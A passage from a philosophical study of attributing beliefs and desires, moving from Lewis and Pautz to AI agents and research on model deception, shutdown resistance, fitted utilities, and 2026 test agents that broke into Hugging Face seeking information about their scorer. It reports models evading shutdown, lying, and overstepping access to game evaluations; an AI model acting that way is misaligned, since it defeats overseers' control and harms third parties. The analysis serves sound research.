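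Lewis wants more than Davidson does, since he expected at most one interpretation to satisfy all his principles perfectly. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that the causal roles in everyday psychology pick out a physical state, which we label with credences and utilities much as we label temperatures with numbers. We might therefore find exactly one state of Karl's brain that plays the role of his whole system of beliefs and desires and still have two ways to label it, whereas the detective's inquiry would end once he found out who X is.

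Lewis's principles about reasonable beliefs and desires are meant to provide a way to choose between such labels. The claim that one pair is correct depends on these principles, because defining the states jointly does not establish it. Williams's requirement of responsiveness to reasons is meant to serve the same purpose, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* cites an argument by Hattiangadi (2020) that this requirement still leaves the interpretation underdetermined.

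### Anti-rational agents and ordinary mistakes

Joint individuation gives a good answer to the explanation that the woman always does what she least wants. Suppose an inner state reliably leads her to take whatever steps she thinks will get her home. If we define a desire partly by what it leads people to do, this state is a desire to get home. Someone who calls it a desire to stay out, and adds that she always acts against her desires, is describing the same state and mislabelling it.

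On this view, an agent who acted against all her desires would not really have those desires, and perhaps would not be an agent. But the reply depends on the word "all". Everyone sometimes acts against what they want or misjudges how to get it, so a definition that applies to people can't exclude every explanation that includes a mistake.

Suppose that staying to talk after eleven will certainly make the woman miss her bus, and that taking the taxi instead would lower her utility by 20 units. On one account, she would get 5 units from the extra conversation and thinks she has only a 20% chance of missing the bus. She stays because her expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 5. On another account, she knows she will miss the bus but stays because she would get 25 units from the conversation. She acts sensibly given her beliefs and desires on both accounts, but on the first she is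 mistaken about the bus.

A clause tying credence to evidence seems to favour the account on which she knows she will miss it, because she has had plenty of Fridays to learn from. But people underestimate how long things will take even when they have got it wrong before. An interpreter who always chose the more rational account would attribute far too few ordinary mistakes to people. The imperfect standards that Lewis took from everyday psychology allow for such errors, so they permit both accounts.

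A friend could try to settle the matter by warning her that she is about to miss the bus. If she leaves at once, she seems to have wanted to catch the bus but misjudged the time. If she stays, she may have preferred the company all along, or she may not have believed the warning. Assuming that an agent must be mostly rational does not help us choose between these two explanations, because she is mostly rational on both.

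### What if two pairs remain?

Suppose two accounts still fit after we have used every clause we can defend. A realist about beliefs and desires will say that one account may still be true, and the obvious place to look for what makes it true is inside the person. Williams requires each of a person's core beliefs to correspond to a distinct inner state, partly to exclude machines that look up their responses, like Peacocke's Martian marionette. If the woman misjudges the time, one of her inner states might represent a 20% chance of missing the bus.

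Pautz thinks this makes beliefs depend too much on hidden facts. He imagines that Karl is enjoying vanilla ice cream and has sentences in his brain that encode his beliefs and desires. For ten seconds, some of these sentences swap places with others. The sentence that now plays the role of a belief means that the ice cream is bitter and disgusting, and the one that plays the role of a desire means that he will have this disgusting stuff in his mouth. Karl goes on eating, and everything tastes the same to him. If the meanings of the inner sentences determined what he believed and wanted, he would have acquired a bizarre belief and a matching desire without noticing. Pautz finds this absurd, and he uses a similar case involving inner words for red and green to object to Williams.

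Pautz also describes a prehistoric human whose brain has a separate state for each belief, and a twin whose brain is a network with no such separate states. The two have the same experiences and would behave identically in any situation. By Williams's condition, the twin has no beliefs. It also implies that someone whose brain switched between the two kinds every hour would repeatedly gain and lose all their beliefs without noticing.

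These examples are a serious problem for a realist who relies only on hidden machinery, but less so for one who also relies on experience. The woman who misjudged the time might be dismayed to see the bus pull away, while the woman who wanted to stay might feel little. But a difference in credence may not always come with a difference in feeling. A person with a credence of 0.38 in rain may feel just like someone with a credence of 0.4. The realist must then accept that the difference could be real even though nobody could ever detect it in what the person feels or does.

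An indeterminist says there is no further fact. If Lewis's rule for names applied strictly, this would mean that the umbrella buyer had no credence in rain, because no credence would be the only one that fitted. Pautz's account of Karl suggests a milder version, on which a person has whatever beliefs and desires all the best interpretations agree on. If those interpretations give the umbrella buyer credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.5, it is true that she thinks rain no more likely than not and that she would rather stay dry, but it is neither true nor false that her credence is exactly 0.4.

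This matters very little when the interpretations differ by only a few hundredths, but it matters much more in the case of the bus. A friend who wonders whether to make the woman leave at eleven wants to know whether she would be grateful. If there is no fact about whether she wants to catch the bus more than she wants to stay, there may be no fact about whether the friend would be helping her get what she wants.

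## Do AI agents meet the conditions for having beliefs and desires?

The woman at the bus stop has beliefs and desires, even if no fact settles exactly which, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent has any. Most of the agents they discuss run on a *large language model*, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. An agent adds a program that lets the model keep notes, use tools and carry out plans. If nothing can have beliefs without desires, an accurate picture of the world is not enough to show that such a system believes anything.

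### The party planner

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some of these agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories of these states. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a file where a program records in English what the resident observes. The program passes the most relevant entries to the language model GPT-3.5, which draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met everyone in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

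Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each half of the definition depends on the other, so a system has to satisfy both. The party planner seems to do so, because its many conversations have little in common except the goal of holding a party, and they serve that goal only if what its file records about the town is true.

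The planner also does well on theories that require particular kinds of inner state. Fodor held that beliefs and desires must have contents that can be true or false, must cause behaviour, and must largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The entries in the planner's files are English sentences, and they affect what it does. Lewis's definition fits too, because the programmers designed the files to play the roles that beliefs and desires have in everyday psychology. Eric Schwitzgebel's account is less favourable. On his view, belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would at best be a borderline believer. Theories that define belief by the actual workings of the human mind might exclude the planner altogether.

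An entry counts as a desire only if it combines with the agent's other entries in many different situations; writing "You desire" in front of it isn't enough. Peacocke's Martian-controlled body failed this condition because its instructions were unconnected. The planner is more likely to meet it, because the program can supply the same entry whenever it is relevant. If someone changed the entry about where the party would be, the agent should send its guests to the new place and hang the decorations there too. Making such changes one at a time would be a better test than a single successful party.

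### A name that the model coined

The question is harder for language models without files of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's rival view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier knows nothing about him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that most of the new sentences a language model produces get their meaning second-hand in a similar way. They imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with a random one. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" would be new, false and meaningful, but we would not need to suppose that the program believed it.

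Invented names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up a name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though very probably no one had used it for him before. The reference is also hard to trace to a person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt and no user had meant anything by it.

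The simplest explanation may be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat the success of such explanations as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

The evidence for desire is fairly thin, because the user asked for everything the model was apparently trying to do. The evidence for belief is also incomplete. The famous pamphlet fits the Abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre, and Sieyès lived until 1836. The model may have chosen Robespierre and been wrong about him, or it may have chosen nobody and blended the lives of several revolutionaries. To find out, we could ask many more questions about Marion Starlight in different orders and see whether the answers consistently fit one man. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim to have shown how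 reliably models succeed at such tasks.

### More evidence of knowledge than of goals

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one of their main examples, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that predict what is on each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. The network did just as well in those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

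Chalmers notes that when the researchers altered the network's activity so that it represented a white tile instead of a black one, its next moves fit a board with a white tile there. The representation therefore affects what the network does, as well as giving an outside observer information about the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. They mention a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) of chatbots playing economic games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the recipient. Coding agents provide more striking evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the state of the code and wants to give the user what she asked for.

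But the user supplies these goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that an agent's behaviour reflects its original training, its later training, its standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority, so its apparent goals may not form a coherent set. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change an agent's behaviour.

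The first two points seem less damaging. An employee can take on her firm's goals and really want to achieve them, and the residents of Smallville kept their records from one day to the next. Instability is harder to dismiss because, on Stalnaker's definition, a desire has to show up in behaviour across a range of circumstances. If an agent protects a file when the user says "please" and deletes it when she doesn't, it is hard to say what the agent was trying to do.

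Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that the model does have a stable goal, which is to please whoever it is talking to. Its statements vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This reply faces the umbrella problem. Suppose a chatbot tells a beginner that his poem is excellent and tells an editor that the same poem is weak. It may want to be accurate and have no settled view of the poem, or it may think the poem is weak and want to please them both. We could learn more by asking it which of the beginner's poems he should enter for a prize, because pleasing him in the long run would then require an honest judgement.

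### Can a system know things and want nothing?

If beliefs are by definition states that guide a system towards what it desires, a chatbot can't know a great deal without wanting anything, though people often describe chatbots that way. On this strict view, a model with a detailed picture of the world but no stable goals would have no beliefs, however accurate the probes were. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that interpretationists treat belief and desire as a package, and that even on Fodor's view, we can't generally separate beliefs from desires entirely.

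The connection also supports the view that AI agents have beliefs. A sceptic who grants that a coding agent is trying to make a program work will find it hard to deny that the agent considers some changes more likely to work than others. Otherwise it would have no reason to make one change first and another after that failed. Good evidence that a system pursues a goal by different means in different circumstances is therefore also evidence that it has beliefs.

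A system might have quite definite beliefs even if it is indeterminate which of several similar goals it has. For example, we could say that the Othello network wants to make legal moves, or that it wants to continue each list of moves as a real game would. Where these goals lead to the same moves, its play does not determine which one it has. But on both accounts, the network believes that the same square holds a black tile. The strict view rules out beliefs only in a system with no goals, or with goals too unstable for beliefs to serve.

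One could also reject the strict view, which doesn't follow from Peacocke's local holism. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests that it may be right to attribute states like belief and desire, which come in degrees, to language models in a limited way. On this approach, a model with unstable goals could have states that are somewhat like beliefs.

Chalmers suggests another way to avoid the dispute. We can speak of an AI system's "models" and "goals", which he calls *generalised propositional attitudes*, without deciding whether it has a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. This vocabulary is useful, but it doesn't let us separate a system's models from its goals from behaviour alone. Suppose one thermostat reads the temperature correctly and aims at 70, while another reads it 5 degrees too high and aims at 75. Both turn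 on the heating whenever the room is below 70, so we have to look at the sensor or the dial to tell a mistaken reading from a different goal.

### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure objectively how far a system pursues a goal. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which is based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is doing its best to achieve a given goal. A mouse in a maze scores highly if it keeps turning towards some cheese, and low if it turns at random. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't care. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that technical problems like this could easily be fixed.

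Rajcic and Søgaard put more weight on the question of which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could always describe its goal in more detail. A second mouse after the same cheese adds another difficulty. The first mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

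This conclusion seems too strong. We can swap one piece of cheese for another and see whether the mouse still goes after it. Such experiments will never exclude every description of its goal, but they exclude many, whoever carries them out. It may be difficult to calculate how two rivals should behave, but that is no reason to think that neither has a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They are right that it makes little sense to ask how goal-directed an AI agent is without specifying a goal, but this is also true of people.

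In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues for a different requirement, unity of purpose. Accounts like Dennett's already require a system's goals to fit together to some extent, because they attribute goals based on a pattern in its behaviour. Realists who look for separate inner representations might instead find many goals inside a system that acts on each in turn and undoes its own work, so Shea argues that they should add the requirement.

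Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. He has to weigh these goals against each other fairly consistently, or he will keep sacrificing first one and then the other. Shea regards unity of purpose as a matter of degree and notes that people are often incoherent. But he thinks a system needs better ways of keeping its goals coherent as its methods of pursuing them become more complex.

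Unity of purpose matters for beliefs as well. Suppose a coding agent skips a slow check in the morning but runs it in the afternoon, when nothing else has changed. If its goals are stable, we have reason to think it has become less confident in its code. But if it may have started to care more about mistakes, its behaviour is no evidence of a change in confidence. If its goals change from step to step, we can explain almost anything it does without saying what it believes.

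### The model, the run or the character

So far, "the agent" has been ambiguous. It could mean the trained model, whose *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same from one conversation to the next. It could also mean a single run of the model, such as one conversation, or the character that the model presents to the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation mainly concern the model and questions about action mainly concern the chatbot, though they discuss the two together. Whatever we choose as the subject must have both the beliefs and the desires. If Ann thinks it will rain and Bea wants to stay dry, that gives neither of them a reason to take an umbrella.

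The trained model has the most knowledge, but it is hard to say what it wants. In Smallville, the same language model wrote every resident's plans. If the residents' goals belonged to the model, it would want to hold a party as one resident and something different as another. It seems better to treat the party planner as the model together with that resident's file. If we replaced GPT-3.5 with another model and kept the file, the goal of holding a party would remain, although much of the background knowledge might change.

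It is easier to attribute both knowledge and goals to a single run of a model, such as one conversation, than to its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the suggestion that a chatbot asked to write poetry one day and play chess the next is in effect two agents, and only the second wants to win at chess. They also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stop changing after training, but the model can take account of new information within a conversation. A run might therefore have beliefs in Helton's sense even if the weights do not.

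This solution becomes too easy if we take every inconsistency to show only that another agent has taken over, because then nothing could count against unity of purpose. We should at least expect a run to be coherent from beginning to end. For example, a chess player that stopped trying to win whenever someone mentioned the weather would hardly count as an agent, even within a single game.

The character a chatbot plays is the most visible candidate for having beliefs and desires. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate who thinks the Earth is flat and wants to find treasure. We can explain the pirate's remarks by his beliefs and desires, but we could do the same for a pirate in a novel. Shevlin argues that comparing chatbots to role players is incomplete because role play usually presupposes an agent who plays the role. We would still have to ask what that agent believes and wants.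 It might know that the Earth is round and want to entertain the user.

The party planner shows that this distinction is not always clear. Its goal, too, came from a description of a character. But the character's plans governed everything it did in Smallville, and it had no audience to pretend for. If a system always acted on a character's goals, even when a different prompt gave it the chance to stop, it would be hard to say why those goals were merely part of a role. A chatbot that stops playing a pirate as soon as the user changes the subject is much more plausibly pretending.

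### Looking inside

Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, which would take a full description of an AI system's computation and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The logger would have to identify the attitude as well as the content, because researchers who find that a system is representing a war also need to know whether it believes that a war has started or is trying to start one.

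Current methods can identify states like beliefs much more easily than goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they know the right answer. They can check whether there is a black tile on a square, but they have no similar way to check what a network's goals are. Models that reason in writing sometimes state their goals, but Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the reasons a model gives for an answer are often not the ones that led to it.

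Even the belief-like states may be less like beliefs than they seem. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when others prompted a similarly altered model with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably have thought of it.

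Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't interpret internal findings like these without studying behaviour in many settings. They distinguish believing something from what Michael Bratman called accepting it, which is treating it as good enough to act on. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister might accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what she says, and we might not be able to tell from a probe which one it had detected. To find out, we would have to vary her evidence and the stakes, since belief should respond to the evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes.

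Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. Researchers studying how a language model chooses the last word of a rhyming couplet found that a word it doesn't use can still influence the line. The model might settle on "hat", for example, while keeping the line compatible with "cat". On one interpretation, this means the model isn't committed enough to "hat" to count as intending to use it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves them a good alternative if something goes wrong. To tell whether the model intends to use "hat", we would need to see how it behaves when that word becomes unavailable.

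Friedman and Duede therefore recommend starting with behaviour, and treating the conversation as the environment in which a language model acts. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They cite research on weakly electric fish as a precedent. Neuroscientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals spread across the whole body, but they realised that signals from prey cover a narrower area only when they watched the fish hunt. This led them to a mechanism for filtering signals, which they would otherwise have missed.

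Chalmers and Friedman and Duede disagree less than it may seem. Chalmers thinks that what a state represents depends partly on what it leads a system to do, and that having beliefs and desires plausibly involves acting on them together. Friedman and Duede don't want researchers to stop studying what happens inside systems. But they are right that a probe can't establish all that a label such as "belief" implies, which includes how the system would act if its evidence or goals were different.

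### What internal evidence adds to the exchange test

Suppose a coding agent can run a check that would find any bug in its code, and it runs the check only if this takes less than 10 minutes. It may have a credence of 0.1 that there is a bug and consider a missed bug as bad as losing 100 minutes. Or it may have a credence of 0.5 and consider a missed bug as bad as losing 20 minutes. Its choices about the check would be the same either way.

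Suppose researchers find two states inside the agent. The first gets stronger when a test fails and weaker when one passes. If the researchers strengthen it artificially, the agent waits longer for the check and warns the user that the code may be faulty. The second gets stronger when the user mentions that the code is for a hospital. Strengthening it also makes the agent wait longer, but doesn't affect what the agent says about the code. The first looks like a belief about bugs and the second like a concern about their consequences.

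Anyone who assigns the agent different beliefs and desires now has more to explain. If the first state were a desire to avoid bugs, its dependence on which tests had failed would be odd. This evidence comes partly from inside the agent and partly from its behaviour, as Friedman and Duede would expect. It would give good reason to reject an interpretation on which the agent is sure that its code is perfect and runs checks because it enjoys them.

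Seeing the machinery may not settle how strong the agent's beliefs and desires are. Suppose that when the first state has a certain strength, the code has a bug half the time. The state then carries the information that a bug is as likely as not, but the agent may still be overconfident and treat the chance of a bug as one in ten. To find out, we would have to see how later computation uses the state, but the state's effect on the check also depends on how much the agent minds a bug. A bet on whether there is a bug might help, provided that the agent values the prize equally whether or not there is one. That assumption caused trouble with Ann and Cal, and seeing the machinery doesn't make it true.

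Researchers might also find only one state, a kind of urgency that increases both when a test fails and when the user mentions a hospital. If this state alone determined what the agent did, nothing inside the agent would correspond separately to its credence or its concern. A realist could not then use the mechanism to choose between the two pairs of credence and concern, and complete knowledge of the computation would support the view that there is no further fact about which pair the agent has.

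*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a problem for thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no single list of attitudes for a logger to recover, and the logger's output will depend on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the interpretationist approach or find stricter constraints.

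A logger could instead record only what all the best interpretations have in common, such as that the agent's credence in a bug is between 0.1 and 0.5. But if a developer learned only that an agent either believed its code was sound or merely wanted her to believe so, she would still not know whether to trust it.

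## Attributing motives to particular AI agents: four cases

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI systems also have to separate what a system believes from what it wants others to believe, because they can test a detector only on examples where they already know whether the system was lying.

### Labelling a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The paper discusses detectors for *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so a false statement alone does not count.

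In one experiment, standing instructions told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. If a user asks Gemini what it is and it answers "Qwen", there are at least three possible explanations for that answer.

| What Gemini believes | What Gemini wants | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|
| It is Gemini, and the user does not know this | To mislead the user | Yes |
| It is Gemini, and the user knows this is a game | To play its part | No |
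| It is Qwen | To answer truthfully | No, it is mistaken |

Smith and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by getting models to drop the claim. They did the same with scenarios from MASK, a set of tests of model honesty. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent who knows of an incident at the facility it guards, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own stiff posture and steady voice. When told "You can stop roleplaying now" after MASK scenarios and asked about itself, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini.

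Gemini was much harder to persuade that it wasn't Qwen. Strong evidence sometimes worked, but ordinary questions did not, and Smith and colleagues think the instruction "You are Qwen" probably changed what Gemini believed. They considered whether Gemini was just obeying, and replied that "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. This is some evidence for a changed belief, but an obedient model might also treat the two instructions differently, because only the instruction to pretend implies that the model is not really Qwen.

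Smith and colleagues also asked models whether they would expect to meet such instructions in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK scenarios implausible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the writer's job, it very often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer, which it seldom did for instructions from real users. This suggests it took the President's question for fiction. However, the question about plausibility may have made it suspicious for the first time, so its answer doesn't show what it believed while playing the secret agent.

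A model may also have mixed motives. In another test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, as if to mislead him, but then explained that it was trying to frustrate his plan. Because this explanation would undermine any deception, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma wanted both to refuse and to obey the demand for one letter. They concede that it may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to hide its intention.

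Some apparent lies may involve no belief about the listener. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have learned only a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is sceptical, it has probably learned that whining gets the door opened, and isn't trying to change what the owner thinks. Researchers can similarly vary a model's evidence about what its listener believes and see whether its answers change.

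A model sometimes writes in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before answering, that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that this is usually enough to label its behaviour deceptive. But researchers who relied on it alone would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't state its intention. Questioning the model can also miss deception, because a model that is keeping up a lie may lie in its answers. Researchers then have to judge what it believes from what it says in other contexts, and the Qwen experiment suggests that its beliefs may change between contexts.

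### Carrying on after a shutdown notice

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models got round the shutdown and went on answering.

A model that did this may have wanted to keep running. Or it may have wanted to do what the user asked and believed that the user cared more about the maths than about the shutdown. It may even have believed that the notice was a puzzle it was meant to find a way round.

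The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, whose results Thorstad cites, ran a similar test and varied the instructions. At first, Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs, though the team counted even an attempt to save its work against the model. When the user warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, it complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the user made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the notice added that someone would wipe the machine and replace the model with a newer one. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

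The model learns from the clarification what the user cares about most. If it resisted because it was unsure of this, we would expect it to stop, and it did. But a model with a mild wish to keep running and a stronger wish to obey would also stop. Similarly, Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks.

Another version of the test separates the explanations better. The team went back to the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the maths. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have as much reason to resist as before, while one that only wanted to finish the maths would have none. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. If Gemini had a 0.3% chance of resisting in each run, there was about a 95% chance that it would have resisted at least once. Its chain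 of thought in the earlier runs also supports the explanation that it wanted to finish the maths. Whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress.

This explanation is not entirely reassuring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that self-preservation helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so a model that cares only about its current task may resist any shutdown that would interrupt it. Thorstad replies that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and need not pursue survival just because it would serve one of them. The clarified instructions seem to have worked because the models cared about obeying them, which fits Thorstad's reply. But this result doesn't show what a model would do if nobody told it that the shutdown took priority.

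Thorstad concludes that such experiments provide little evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which the models could do no serious harm. Thorstad adds that the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. This is a good reason not to generalise about AI models, but Grok 4 is the most interesting of the thirteen for studying motives, because uncertainty about priorities explains its behaviour least well. It would be useful to test Grok 4 with the shutdown moved to after the maths, since it was not among the DeepMind team's three models.

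Gemini's chain of thought also often included doubts about whether the set-up was a trick. A model that doubts anyone will shut it down has little reason to resist, however much it wants to keep running. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to show that a model believed the notice, which is as hard as showing that Gemini believed it was Qwen.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

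In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried on a much larger scale to measure what language models want. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to account for any tendency to choose the first or second.

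From these answers they estimated a utility for every outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. As with the softmax dogs, how often an agent makes the less usual choice indicates how far apart its options are in value.

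The larger models' answers fitted this scheme better. These models seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and for the largest models the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

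These results make it hard to dismiss the larger models' answers as random. But Ann and Cal were consistent too, and their choices did not separate their beliefs from their desires. The same difficulty arises here because the models are asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. As in Jeffrey's theory, a model is comparing pieces of news, and how good each piece is depends on what the model thinks it implies.

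Mazeika and colleagues found GPT-4o willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It may care more about people in Japan. Or it may care about everyone equally but believe that nine of the ten Americans would survive anyway, in which case news that all ten will survive would be worth only one extra life to it. It may also have no settled concern for either group and just want to give the answer it thinks the questioner expects. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. This could mean that it hides its preference or that it has no settled one.

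We could test the explanation about survival by stating in both options that everyone mentioned will otherwise die and that nothing else will change. If GPT-4o cares more about Japanese lives, the rate should stay near ten to one. If it was considering who would survive anyway, the rate should fall to about one to one. We could test whether it was trying to please the questioner by varying who seems to be asking.

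The forced choices yield a utility for each outcome but no separate credences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They found that the larger a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the gamble's expected utility at the stated odds. This is a check on the method because the utilities of the prizes came from how consistently the model chose between them, and were not guaranteed to work as weights in a gamble. But the researchers supplied the odds, so the result is evidence of how a model uses a probability it has been given, and only weak evidence of what it believes when nobody states one.

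In other questions, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For the larger models, for example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of their utilities for individual candidates winning, weighted by likelihood. How much this shows about their desires depends on whether there is an independent measure of those likelihoods. Suppose there are only two possible candidates, with utilities of 10 and 0, and the party's victory has a utility of 6. A credence of 0.6 in the first candidate gives the right average, but if we chose the credence to fit, the model would pass the test with any utility between 0 and 10 for the party's victory.

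Ramsey's method could provide an independent measure of the model's credence. If the model were indifferent between having a 60% chance of getting a parrot and getting a parrot only if the first candidate becomes the nominee, its credence that this candidate will be the nominee would be 0.6, assuming that it values a parrot equally whether or not the candidate is nominated.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, which suggests that the models internally represent something like the ranking. But if a fitted utility reflects both a model's desires and its expectations about consequences, a probe trained to predict that utility will too. Researchers would need separate probes, trained on the models' probability estimates, to distinguish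 the two.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking ability. Their developers had not intended this, which raised the question of what the agents thought they were doing.

About 700 agents running on OpenAI models joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague examined the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used other AI agents to read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and to note every apparent motive.

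| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

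The classifying agents named understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The scorer mattered so much partly because the agents falsely believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them for using a forbidden route. OpenAI used no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they already had. An agent that wanted full marks therefore had a reason to find out about the scorer only because of this false belief. An agent that wanted to solve the task properly would have had more use for other agents' solutions, though many agents were already confident that their task was impossible.

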